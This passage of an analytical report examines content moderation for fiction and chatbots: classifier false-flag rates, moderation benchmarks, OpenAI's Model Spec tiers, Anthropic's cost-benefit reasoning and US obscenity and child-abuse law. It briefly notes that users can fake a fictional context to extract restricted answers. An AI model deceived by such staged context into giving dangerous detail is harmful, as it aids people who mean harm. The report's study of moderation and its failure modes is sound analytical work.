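| Only in one story in ten, at ten times the rate | 9.5% | 10% |
| On every segment of a story or on none | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Correlated errors therefore reduce the number of stories that get a false flag, but they can concentrate those flags on particular writers. In the third row, nine writers in ten never get a false flag, while the tenth has a 95 percent chance of one on a 300-segment story. The writers who get flagged are probably those whose subject the classifier handles badly, such as war.

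Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found this kind of clustering in 1.25 million comments on news sites. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, which comments were toxic, and compared its answers with the votes of human raters. When Haiku wrongly flagged a comment, it was 1.83 times as likely as otherwise to flag a harmless reply to it. The figure for a single human rater was 1.43.

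Yue and Vance also traced many of Haiku's errors to the word "you". Haiku flagged 12 percent of the harmless comments that did not contain "you" or a related word, and 51 percent of those with four or more such words. For a single rater, the figures were 6 and 10 percent. Changing "you" to "they" in harmless replies deep in a thread reduced Haiku's false flags from 28 to 20 percent. These were online comments, not fiction, but a classifier with the same fault might flag a chapter full of dialogue more often than one full of description.

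Qwen3Guard's rule of requiring two flags in a row helps guard against stray errors. If errors were independent and affected one segment in a thousand, the rule would cut the risk of a false alarm across 1,000 segments from 63 percent to about 0.1 percent. But if half of all false flags were immediately followed by another, the risk would still be about 22 percent. Qwen3Guard applies the rule to neighbouring tokens, which share almost all their preceding text, so their errors are likely to be closely linked.

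Published tests are often too small to show whether a classifier is accurate enough for long works. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 moderation systems, and the best caught 93 to 96 percent of harmful material. Its test of replies has 300 harmless examples. A system that passed all 300 could still wrongly flag up to 1 percent of harmless replies, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and at that rate it would flag nearly every harmless story of 300 segments. *BELLS-O* also left out borderline prompts, so it doesn't cover cases like the massacre chapter.

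### What the prompt and the previous message add

A reply can be impossible to judge without the prompt. "Yes, that would work" is harmless or dangerous depending on the question, and a polite paragraph with no alarming words may answer a terrible request. Reading the prompt can also show that a reply that sounds bad is harmless because it never gives the user what they asked for.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a test around this idea in *HarmMetric Eval*. They count a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the harmful request and useful for carrying it out. For each request, they collected harmful replies and eight harmless ones that were safe, irrelevant or useless. They checked whether nearly twenty automatic judges ranked the harmful replies higher. The best existing judge scored 0.823 out of 1.

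Judges based on language models tended to overrate the harm in replies that agreed to help but contained nothing useful, even when the judges' instructions said to treat such replies as harmless. Two old measures that mostly count the words a reply shares with a reference answer did better. A live filter could hardly use them, because it would need a harmful reference answer for every possible request. But their success suggests the language models gave too much weight to a reply's willing tone and too little to its content.

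Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested how often context changes whether people judge an online comment toxic. They gave the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two groups of raters and showed only one group the previous comment and the discussion's title. The label changed for just 13 comments (5.2 percent), of which nine became toxic with context and four stopped being toxic. The researchers also trained classifiers on 20,000 other comments and found no evidence that adding context improved them.

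A year later, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 comments from news sites in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021). This time, when context changed the ratings, it usually made comments seem milder. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3 percent of comments and rose for 9.6 percent. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7 percent, close to the earlier result. But on comments whose scores shifted noticeably with context, an existing classifier made smaller errors when it also received the previous comment. The 2020 study had probably found no benefit because such comments were rare in its data.

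Most comments are harmless with or without context, so the figure of about 5 percent understates the importance of context. A company mainly needs to know how often context changes the verdict on comments it would otherwise remove. Yue and Vance report that, among 9,903 replies from the 2021 data, raters who saw each reply alone called 7.2 percent toxic, while raters who also saw the previous comment called only 1.2 percent toxic. So at least five in six of the replies called toxic when shown alone lost that label when shown with the previous comment. The two groups of raters worked on different platforms, which may explain part of the gap.

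Language models do not always use context as people do. Haiku's ratings wrongly indicated that comments became more toxic deeper in a thread, and giving it the previous comment made this error larger. In another comparison, showing the previous comment strengthened the link between toxic comments and toxic replies in human ratings, but weakened it in the ratings of every language model tested. So a company can't assume that giving a classifier more context will bring its scores closer to human judgment.

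### Labelling a whole conversation

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) judge each conversation as a whole. They mark it separately for *intent*, meaning that someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and *content*, meaning that harmful material appeared. Both work at Cisco, which sells software for filtering AI systems.

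| | Harmful content appears | No harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful intent** | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and gets it | The user asks and the chatbot refuses |
| **No harmful intent** | A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse from it | Ordinary conversation, including safe discussion of harassment |

A company can then act on either mark. A public chatbot might block only harmful content, while an employer might also want a record of repeated attempts to get it. Obscenity law often combined the two, as when Cockburn inferred Henry Scott's intent from the pamphlet's likely effect.

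Berlin and Swanda replaced the usual one-paragraph definition of each harm with a much longer document, which they call a constitution. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long and includes worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. They improved these documents by having models from different companies label the same conversations. When the models disagreed, another AI system traced the disagreement to a gap in the text and drafted a change, which a person accepted or rejected.

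In a test of the result, six models labeled 1,200 real chatbot conversations for each of three harms. With paragraph definitions, the other five models disagreed with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on about 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the long definitions, the stronger models disagreed with it on fewer than 3 per 1,000. The largest improvement was for intent to harass, where one model's disagreements fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000, a factor of 57. The smallest was from 2.5 to 1.7. Part of the gain came from explicit exclusions that the paragraph definitions lacked, such as one for fiction with no real target.

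They also compared people with models on 392 conversations from a standard safety test. Both groups worked from the long definitions.

| Harm | Three people not unanimous, per 1,000 | Three models not unanimous, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Nonviolent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Some annotators chose one category when several applied, and some reacted to alarming words without following the written steps. Berlin and Swanda think people cannot keep hundreds of lines of rules in mind. Jurors usually hear a much shorter test and may have too little guidance.

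Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The figures are also low partly because harm is rare. If only a few conversations in every 1,000 contain harassment, one disagreement per 1,000 can still involve a large share of the harassment cases. As few as sixteen conversations in the sample counted as harassment under the long definition. Many of the remaining disagreements were about how suspicious a judge should be of the user, which even the 300-line definition had not settled.

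### Whether models apply the criterion they receive

Separate marks for intent and content are useful only if a model judges the two separately. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* with three criteria: *appearance* (whether a text contains strongly offensive language), *intention* (whether its author supports harm) and *demonstration* (whether it contains details someone could act on). The massacre chapter might fail on appearance but pass on the other two.

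They gave four models texts from four existing datasets and asked about one criterion at a time. The datasets had only one combined label per text, so to get a correct answer for each criterion, they had a fifth model, GPT-4.1, score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as harmful themes and step-by-step detail. They then turned the scores into labels with fixed formulas. For example, a text failed on demonstration if its harmful theme scored above 3 and either its practical steps or its vivid detail scored above 4. Five people checked 200 texts, and the majority's answers matched the labels on 82 percent of them for appearance, 84 percent for intention and 98 percent for demonstration.

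Cases in which two criteria call for different answers are revealing, because a model that reacts only to how bad a text seems will answer both questions the same way and get one wrong. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the models matched the original combined labels 90 to 94 percent of the time. But when intention and demonstration called for different answers, they got both right in only 6 to 17 percent of cases, compared with the 25 percent expected from flipping a coin for each question. On the other three datasets, the models got both right between 22 and 53 percent of the time.

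In one example, a user asked how to kill someone and escape punishment. The question showed harmful intent but contained no instructions. The Llama model still marked it as failing both tests. On questions of appearance, the models mostly erred by flagging too much, including jokes and quotations.

Some of these failures may be labeling errors, since people fairly often disagreed with the formulas about intention. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately left some ambiguity in the criteria to match real policies, so definitions as long as Cisco's might have helped. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2, are several releases old, and current ones may do better. But the Cisco results don't settle the matter, because two models that both confuse intent with content will agree with each other. A company that depends on the distinction should test its classifier on conversations where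 the marks for intent and content differ.

### Harmless parts that make a harmful whole

Judging a wider unit leads to a more lenient verdict on the massacre chapter, but in other cases it can lead to a stricter one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for forty short notes to the same person over several weeks. One reads "I saw you at the station", and another mentions a new coat. Each would pass as a friendly message, but together they amount to stalking. In the report's notation, *S*(*w*, *a*) is higher here than *s*(*p*, *a*) for any passage *p*, so a search for the worst passage finds nothing objectionable.

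For the average adult, the worst paragraph of the massacre chapter scored 60 and the whole chapter 30. Suppose the threshold is 50, the worst note scores 10 and the whole set of notes scores 80.

| Flag the text if | Massacre chapter | Forty notes |
|---|---|---|
| The worst part is above 50 | Flagged | Passed |
| The whole is above 50 | Passed | Flagged |
| Either is above 50 | Flagged | Flagged |
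| Both are above 50 | Passed | Passed |

Only the second rule gives a sensible result for both. Adding a whole-text score to an existing passage filter, as in the third row, would catch the notes but not help the novelist.

Berlin and Swanda score whole conversations partly because a reply that looks harmless alone can be harmful given what came before it. The prosecution in *R v GS* reasoned similarly about the defendant's chat comments.

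The removal test from the *Oz* appeal works badly here. Taking away one note leaves thirty-nine that are almost as frightening, so under the test every note would count as a separate item and pass. When harm builds up across several pieces, it makes more sense to ask whether they are aimed at the same person or purpose.

Checking the whole conversation after every turn also takes more computation as the conversation grows. Over forty turns, a classifier that reread the conversation from the start each time would process 820 turns instead of forty. A streaming filter may have to act too early, but a check for this kind of harm can detect it only after it has started to build up. By the time the twentieth note makes the pattern clear, the user already has the first nineteen. If the user asked for each note in a new chat, the company could find the pattern only by keeping the chats and comparing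 them, which would mean monitoring many people who have done nothing wrong.

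## OpenAI's Model Spec: when context excuses a passage and when it does not

Under OpenAI's content policy, context can excuse some kinds of content but not others. The policy written for Qwen3Guard, by contrast, doesn't mention fiction in its definition of violence.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of instructions to the model, with sample replies marked as compliant or violating. Each instruction has a level of authority. Nobody can override a *root* rule in a conversation. OpenAI can vary a *system* rule between products or age groups, but developers and users cannot. *Guidelines* have the lowest authority, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing.

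### Three tiers of content

The October 2025 version sorts disallowed content into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Can context excuse new material? | May the model translate or summarize a copy the user supplies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No | No |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for making weapons or drugs, private personal data | No | Yes |
| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore | Yes | Yes |

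The top two tiers still allow some discussion of their subjects. The model may talk about child sexual abuse in a factual, non-graphic way, for instance when someone describes what happened to them. It may explain what methamphetamine is, its effects and its legal status, but not give quantities, temperatures or times. OpenAI makes no exception for historical questions, even from a historian of the drug trade.

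OpenAI also places extremism, hatred and personal abuse under the heading of sensitive content, but the contexts that count are different for each.

| Content | Level | What can make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Erotica and extreme gore | System | A scientific, historical, news, artistic or other appropriate context |
| Violent extremist agendas | Root | Critical, discouraging or factual discussion, as in news, history or education |
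| Hatred of protected groups | Root | Critical, analytical or educational treatment that does not endorse it |
| Abuse of an individual | User | An explicit request, if no other rule forbids it |

Art appears only in the first row, so the novelist's massacre scene has a clear claim to the exception, but a chapter in which a character reads out a convincing recruitment speech does not. How the last row applies can depend on who the target is. When a balding professor asks for a roast, OpenAI's example of a good response is a set of jokes about the professor's height and hair. When a user wants taunts to use on a gay schoolmate, the model should refuse.

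### Appropriate contexts and serious value

OpenAI's list of contexts that can excuse erotica and gore resembles the one in *Miller*, which protects work with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Both include art and science, but OpenAI's omits politics, adds history and news, and includes the open-ended category "other contexts".

The lists apply to different things, however. Serious value is a quality of the finished work, which a jury can read. A model deciding whether to write a chapter has no chapter to read, so it has to go by the purpose and setting of the request. OpenAI's test could therefore allow a dull news report and exclude a brilliant story because the user never explained its purpose.

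The Spec also treats doubtful cases differently from obscenity law. A prosecutor must prove that a work lacks serious value, so a doubtful work stays lawful, whereas the Spec has the model leave out erotica and extreme gore unless the context makes them appropriate. OpenAI softens this by telling the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, but that helps more with judging a user's motives than with deciding whether a story counts as art.

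### The train, the pamphlet and the slogan

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The compliant reply builds up the tension between the characters but leaves out the explicit details. The violating reply goes on to include those details.

The user asked for fiction, but if every story counted as an artistic context, the exception would permit most of the erotica that the rule prohibits. OpenAI evidently wants something more but doesn't define it. Augustus Hand's test of relevance depends on what the sex contributes to the rest of the story, and this user mentions no other subject. But a user could supply one by adding a sentence saying that the encounter ends Amira's marriage, and it is hard to see why that should make so much difference.

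American law would allow the explicit version in most cases. OpenAI chose a stricter default but acknowledged that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", which it was exploring in 2025.

Another user asks for a pamphlet to convince young people to join the Islamic State. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the model calls the group a terrorist organization, says it does not endorse the group's views, and then writes the pamphlet. OpenAI says the content is disallowed "even with a disclaimer". The disclaimer does not excuse the pamphlet, just as the Voltaire quotation in *Kois* would not excuse an obscene book. A recruiter can also cut the disclaimer off.

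Better context would not excuse the pamphlet either. If the model put it in the middle of forty pages of sound scholarship on propaganda, a judge who followed the *Ulysses* ruling might clear the document as a whole, but the recruiter could still use the pamphlet. OpenAI in effect applies the excerpt rule here. Its compliant reply contains nothing a recruiter could hand out. It explains how recruiters use such pamphlets to promise belonging and press for quick action, then lists warning signs and ways to respond.

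The third user asks for an example of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI's good and bad replies contain the same three-word slogan about Jews, and both date it to the 1930s. The good reply labels the slogan as propaganda and explains that it dehumanizes people, while the bad one adds only that it was common at the time.

A filter that scored only the slogan would give these replies the same score, so OpenAI's verdicts depend on judging each reply as a whole. This standard may be too strict for some users, such as a historian who asks for a plain list of slogans from old leaflets, already knows why they are vile, and doesn't need a comment after each one. In OpenAI's example, though, the user asked for an explanation, and the bad reply left it out.

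A propagandist could just as easily copy the slogan without its explanation as the pamphlet without its disclaimer. The new pamphlet would be ready to use, but they would gain almost nothing from the slogan, since its three words already appear in histories of the period. These two examples call for the reverse of the removal test from the *Oz* appeal. A judge would ignore the rest of the work and ask how someone could still use the passage on its own.

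### Text the user already has

The same concern about what a reply adds explains the last column of the tier table. If a user pastes in restricted or sensitive text, the model may translate it, summarize it, sort it or correct its grammar. It may not fill in missing parts, improve dangerous details or fetch the text from a title or link. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the material gains little from a new version of it and could use other tools to translate or format it.

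A good purpose does not widen this exception, because OpenAI states that there is no "good cause" exception for restricted or sensitive content. A researcher who lacks the material therefore cannot get the model to supply it. For sensitive content, this rule is hard to reconcile with the allowance for science and art, which looks very much like an exception for good causes. The two are consistent only if "good cause" means a worthy reason for wanting content that the context would not otherwise permit.

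Translation is also a doubtful case for OpenAI's reasoning. As with *The Confessional Unmasked*, readers of a translation may gain a lot from it even if the person who asked for it gains little.

### What changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of the Spec organized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Harm minimization includes respecting "firm safety boundaries" and considering an action's foreseeable results.

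In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, which are OpenAI's broadest commitments, did not change. In the 2025 text they rule out using the models to help with child abuse, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The order in which instructions override one another also stayed fundamentally the same.

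The most relevant new section, "Consider context carefully", is mainly about personal context, such as earlier conversations, saved memories and files, and not about whether an artistic purpose excuses gore. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out its main principles. The model should not use information "merely because it is available", and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date, misread or meant for a different audience. It should not treat a single request as a lasting preference, and a preference it has inferred can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

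These principles affect how much material the model considers. In the 2025 text, OpenAI told the model to consider how much time had passed and, when it was unclear whether the user had changed the subject, to assume that earlier parts of the conversation were still relevant. That suits a novel written over forty turns. The new principles call for more caution with separate conversations. If a novelist asked for a bloody massacre in March, the model should not assume in June that the same person wants bloodshed in a story for a school magazine.

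The section also covers who will read the output. In its example, a woman once told the model that she was pregnant. The model may take this into account in a private reply, but must not reveal it in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

A model can apply the right rules to an incomplete text. OpenAI noted in 2025 that ChatGPT may shorten a conversation that is too long for the model, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know what is missing. If this removed the soldier's remorse, the model would be judging an excerpt as if it were the whole conversation.

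Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases. The older pamphlet example has the same weakness. An example in which a serious novel needs the pamphlet would show more about what OpenAI wants. A writer could probably manage with a few phrases from it and a description of its effect on the character, but the novel would suffer if readers are supposed to feel the pamphlet's appeal.

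### When the harm is in the making

American law has its own exception to the whole-work rule. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court reviewed a bookseller's conviction for selling two films that showed sexual conduct by real boys. New York's highest court had reversed the conviction because the state law could also reach medical and educational works. The Supreme Court reinstated the conviction and held that the Miller test does not govern such material.

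As Hyde explains in *Prosecuting the Simulacrum*, a prosecutor in these cases has to show only that the material depicts actual minors engaged in sexual activity. The prosecutor does not have to prove that it is prurient or patently offensive. The Court also held that jurors do not have to consider the material as a whole.

The justices reasoned that making the films abuses the child, that circulating this permanent record of the abuse adds to the harm, and that selling the films gives people a motive to make more. They also thought that such scenes had very little value, and that a film-maker who needed one could use an adult who looked younger.

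None of these reasons depends on how a reader or viewer reacts. The child is harmed before anyone watches the film, and nothing else in the film can undo that harm. *Ferber* therefore makes both of the questions in obscenity law irrelevant: how much of the film a jury watches, and whether the average adult would be offended.

Congress went further in 1996 and banned images that only appeared to show minors, including computer-generated ones. An adult entertainment trade association challenged the law, and the Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), a different case from *Ashcroft v. ACLU*. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that *Ferber* was about how a work was produced, not what it contained, so its reasoning did not apply where no child took part.

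That brought back the ordinary rule. The 1996 law applied regardless of a work's value, so one scene with adult actors playing teenagers could have made a serious film criminal. Kennedy mentioned *Romeo and Juliet* and modern films about teenage sexuality, and wrote that a work's artistic merit does not depend on a single explicit scene.

The government argued that virtual images could help abusers seduce children or encourage them to offend. Kennedy answered that the state cannot ban speech for adults because a child might see it, and that the link to later crimes was too remote. The government also argued that virtual images sustained the market for real ones, but the Court thought it more likely that a legal substitute would drive out the illegal product. The government warned that prosecutors would struggle to prove which images were real. Kennedy replied that the state may not suppress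 lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. The Court did not decide whether the state could ban altered photographs of real children, which it thought closer to *Ferber* because they affect an identifiable child.

### *Anderegg* and images made by AI

In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law that covers obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. Prosecutors in Wisconsin used this law against Steven Anderegg, who they say made such images with Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, and sent some to a minor. They conceded that the images did not depict any real child.

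Anderegg faced charges of producing, distributing and possessing the images, and of transferring them to a minor. The appeal concerned only the possession charge. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, agreed with the trial judge that the government could not punish Anderegg for having the images at home. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), the court's opinion, left the other charges in place.

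The ruling relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's home. The Supreme Court held that a state may ban the sale of obscenity but has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house" what to read or watch. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court refused to extend this protection to images of real children, because punishing people who kept them could shrink the market and so protect victims. Together, the cases give four results.

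| | A real child took part | No real child took part |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | The state may ban it, even at home | The state may ban distribution, but not possession at home |
| Not obscene | The state may ban it, even at home | The First Amendment protects it |

The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines and because *Stanley* covered only obscenity involving adults. According to the full text of the opinion, on Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the decision had rested on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

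The government's other arguments were the ones Kennedy had rejected in 2002. The Supreme Court had left room for evidence of "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the Seventh Circuit thought the government had only repeated itself. The Seventh Circuit judges looked briefly at the research themselves and found the results inconclusive. They had "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to current technology, but lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court.

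In a separate concurrence, Lee and Judge Kolar asked the Supreme Court for guidance. They recalled that Justices O'Connor and Thomas had foreseen the problem in 2002. Thomas had suggested that if technology made it impossible to prove that an image was real, the state might have a compelling reason to regulate some lawful images. Lee cited reports that generated images already take up investigators' time, and that offenders may make pictures of real children look computer-generated.

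Lee also raised a point that the government had not. Researchers had found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for generated images increased demand for real ones for training, the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply after all. The court had too little evidence to decide whether it did.

Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, share the judges' doubts. Clay Calvert argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* (2026) that *Anderegg* shows the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law on obscenity and child pornography for generative AI. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) thinks that the justices in 2002 could not have imagined such images at today's scale, and that their reasoning should be reconsidered.

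The training-data argument is stronger than the argument about proof. If it is right, the distinction between harm and offence still stands, and only the assumption that making a generated image harms nobody is false. The argument about proof would let the state ban one kind of material because it looks like another. It could still be right if investigators cannot tell the two apart, but it departs further from the principle.

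### Whether the tiers follow the same principle

The legal cases suggest that context matters when people object to a passage as offensive, but not when the passage itself does the harm. OpenAI's tiers fit this distinction fairly well. A recipe for a nerve agent works as well in a novel as in a manual, so no plot can excuse it. An explicit killing in a war novel doesn't give readers usable instructions, and its effect depends heavily on the story. According to OpenAI's account of an earlier version of the Spec, no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm, but the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb.

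Making the films in *Ferber* had already injured a child, but a recipe in the restricted tier injures nobody until someone follows it. A company therefore has to guess how many people would use the recipe and how much the model's version would add to what they could find elsewhere, whereas a court can establish that a child appeared in a film.

The prohibited tier goes beyond *Ferber*. OpenAI bans sexual content involving minors in fiction as well as images, even though no child is involved in making a wholly invented story. Under *Free Speech Coalition*, a court would have to consider such a story as a whole. A company may be stricter than the Constitution requires, and it may reasonably judge that very little good fiction needs such a scene in graphic detail. But that judgment is about value and risk, and it does not follow from *Ferber*'s reasoning.

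For some restricted content, context instead determines whether there is any harm, and a good purpose does not excuse harm once it is found. OpenAI allows a persuasive speech for a candidate but not a letter that plays on one neighbour's insecurities to change his vote. The two could share much of their wording, but the letter is harmful because of its target. Whether a telephone number is private also depends on whose it is.

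Framing also affects some practical advice. A shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods should get a list without detailed instructions, while someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting should get a refusal. OpenAI admits that this is not ideal, because a thief can pose as a shop owner, but accepts the risk because withholding all knowledge that could be misused would be impractical.

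The principle also depends heavily on how harm is defined. Cockburn and Blackburn believed that obscene passages poisoned readers as bad bread does, and the excerpt rule followed logically from that belief. Anyone who thinks that reading about a massacre damages people can use the same reasoning to move gore into the restricted tier. The best protection against this is to require evidence of an effect beyond the reader's reaction, as the Court did in *Free Speech Coalition*.

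### Anthropic's imagined senders

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic still sets a few absolute limits, including one on child sexual abuse material. For most other requests, Claude can imagine that 1,000 different users sent the same message.

This can be put as a simple calculation. Let *q* be the share of senders who would use the answer to do harm, *H* the harm each of them would do, and *B* the benefit to each of the others. Answering does more good than harm if

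(1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*,

which is true when *q* is less than 1/(1 + *H*/*B*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that one sender in 500 means harm when a request arrives alone, and one in 10,000 when the same request follows fifteen turns of writing a war novel.

| Request | *H*/*B* | Answer if fewer than this share mean harm | Alone | After fifteen turns of the novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gory scene | 2 | 1 in 3 | Answer | Answer |
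| How long someone can survive a certain wound | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | Decline | Answer |
| A recipe for a nerve agent | 10 million | About 1 in 10 million | Decline | Decline |

The calculation produces tiers similar to OpenAI's without a list of categories. Context changes the answer only in the middle row. For the nerve agent, it would change the answer only if the novel ruled out nearly every dangerous sender, which no novel can do.

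The novel is evidence about who is asking, and people can fake it. Once users learn that fifteen turns of fiction will get an answer about wounds, more of those who mean harm will write them, and the share of bad senders in the last column will rise. In the propaganda example, the context is the critical explanation around the slogan, which is part of the reply and so reaches the reader whatever the user's motives.

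Anthropic's exercise can also handle cases that no list anticipates, such as the novel that needs a recruitment pamphlet. Claude could consider how many of the people sending that request are novelists, how much a finished pamphlet would help a recruiter, and whether a few lines would serve the novel nearly as well. But Claude has to guess at all of this, and a user cannot check the guesses. OpenAI's tiers at least let a writer look up which kinds of content a good reason might excuse.

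## Adults and minors: one chatbot, two audiences

OpenAI can vary its rule on erotica and extreme gore by age group, so ChatGPT could write the full massacre chapter for a forty-year-old novelist and a milder one for a fourteen-year-old. This requires a separate standard for minors and a way to identify them. American courts have worked on both problems since the 1950s, mostly for sexual material.

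### Butler and Ginsberg

Michigan used to make it a crime to sell anyone a book that tended to corrupt the young. Alfred Butler sold one to an adult police officer, and a Detroit judge fined him $100. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the law reduced adults to "reading only what is fit for children" and compared this to burning a house to roast a pig. Michigan already had a separate law against selling such books to children, so it could protect them without restricting adults.

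Butler had also complained that the law condemned books for isolated passages. The trial judge had relied on the offensive language, though he added that the language was unnecessary to the book's theme. In *Butler*, the Supreme Court corrected only the audience by which a book is judged. It left the question of whether to judge excerpts or the whole work for *Roth*, four months later.

Sam Ginsberg ran a stationery shop and lunch counter on Long Island, where he sold "girlie" magazines to a sixteen-year-old boy. The magazines were not obscene for adults, but New York banned selling material "harmful to minors" to anyone under seventeen. The Court upheld his conviction in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). He could not rely on *Butler*, because the law still let him sell the same magazines to anyone aged seventeen or over.

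Under New York's test, a court had to decide whether the material appealed mainly to the prurient interest of minors and whether it had any social importance for them. But the court judged offensiveness by what adults in the community thought suitable for minors. The law applied to single pictures as well as to magazines "taken as a whole".

The Court allowed a separate standard because parents were entitled to the law's support in raising their children and the state had its own interest in children's welfare. The justices doubted that science had established any harm from such magazines, but they required only that legislators could rationally believe the magazines were harmful. The law also protected sellers who made an honest mistake about a buyer's age after a reasonable attempt to learn it.

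### Paxton and the price of an age check

A shopkeeper can ask a young-looking customer for identification, but a website's operator cannot see who is visiting. In 2023 Texas required commercial websites to check that visitors were at least eighteen if more than a third of the material on the site was sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors could prove their age with government identification or transaction records, such as those for a mortgage. Sites that did not comply risked penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors saw the material.

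The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The justices disagreed about the *level of scrutiny*, which determines how strong a justification the state needs.

| Level of scrutiny | What the law must do | Who would have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Have some conceivable reasonable purpose | Texas and the federal appeals court |
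| Intermediate | Advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary | The Supreme Court majority |
| Strict | Serve a compelling interest in the way that restricts speech least | The trial judge and the three dissenters |

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that the power to keep material from children includes the power to require proof of age. Adults have a right to see material that is obscene only for minors, but no right to see it without proving their age. He treated the burden on adults as a side effect of a lawful restriction on children. COPA was different, in his view, because it made publishing the material a crime and offered age checks only as a defence, so a publisher that checked ages might still have to stand trial.

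Justice Elena Kagan answered that the law made it harder for adults to reach speech they had a right to see, and singled out that speech for its content. The Court had applied strict scrutiny to four similar laws, including COPA. She thought the Texas law might survive strict scrutiny, but she wanted the state to show that it could not protect children equally well while burdening adults less.

That is a modest demand, and the majority's reasons for rejecting it are not fully convincing. Thomas was willing to assume that filtering software might work as well or better, but he upheld the law anyway. His best argument was that strict scrutiny is so hard to satisfy that it could endanger ordinary ID checks in shops. Kagan thought careful laws had a real chance of passing, but by Thomas's count the Court had found only one law restricting speech that did.

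Texas's one-third rule is another answer to Kennedy's denominator question in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*. Texas uses an adapted Miller test to decide which material is harmful to minors, then requires a site to check ages if such material makes up more than a third of the whole site. A site with only 900 pornographic videos must check ages. If the owner added 1,800 cookery videos of the same length, the share would fall to exactly a third and the site would no longer have to check, although a child could still watch all 900. The Court accepted that social media sites with plenty of pornography may fall below the limit. Thomas thought Texas could reasonably consider sites with a higher proportion of pornography less suitable for children.

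A general-purpose chatbot would probably fall below the limit as well, since most people use it for other things. Its erotica also doesn't exist until somebody asks for it, so it is unclear what a regulator would count. A chatbot built for sexual role-play is a more likely target.

The justices did not settle whether material must be harmful to a seventeen-year-old or only to a toddler, an ambiguity in COPA that had troubled the Third Circuit. They doubted that a very young child could have a prurient interest, and thought an adolescent might be the right reader to imagine.

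None of this gives states similar power over violent content. When California restricted the sale of violent video games to minors, the Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). A state law requiring proof of age for the massacre chapter would also have to survive strict scrutiny, though OpenAI may ask for proof of age under its own policy.

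### ChatGPT's two versions

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world". This is essentially Frankfurter's argument applied to a company. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban warned that the plan could backfire because parents would not trust the age checks.

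OpenAI delayed this adult mode twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority reported that the company confirmed the decision to the Financial Times and said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the mode still had no launch date. OpenAI does not appear to have announced one since.

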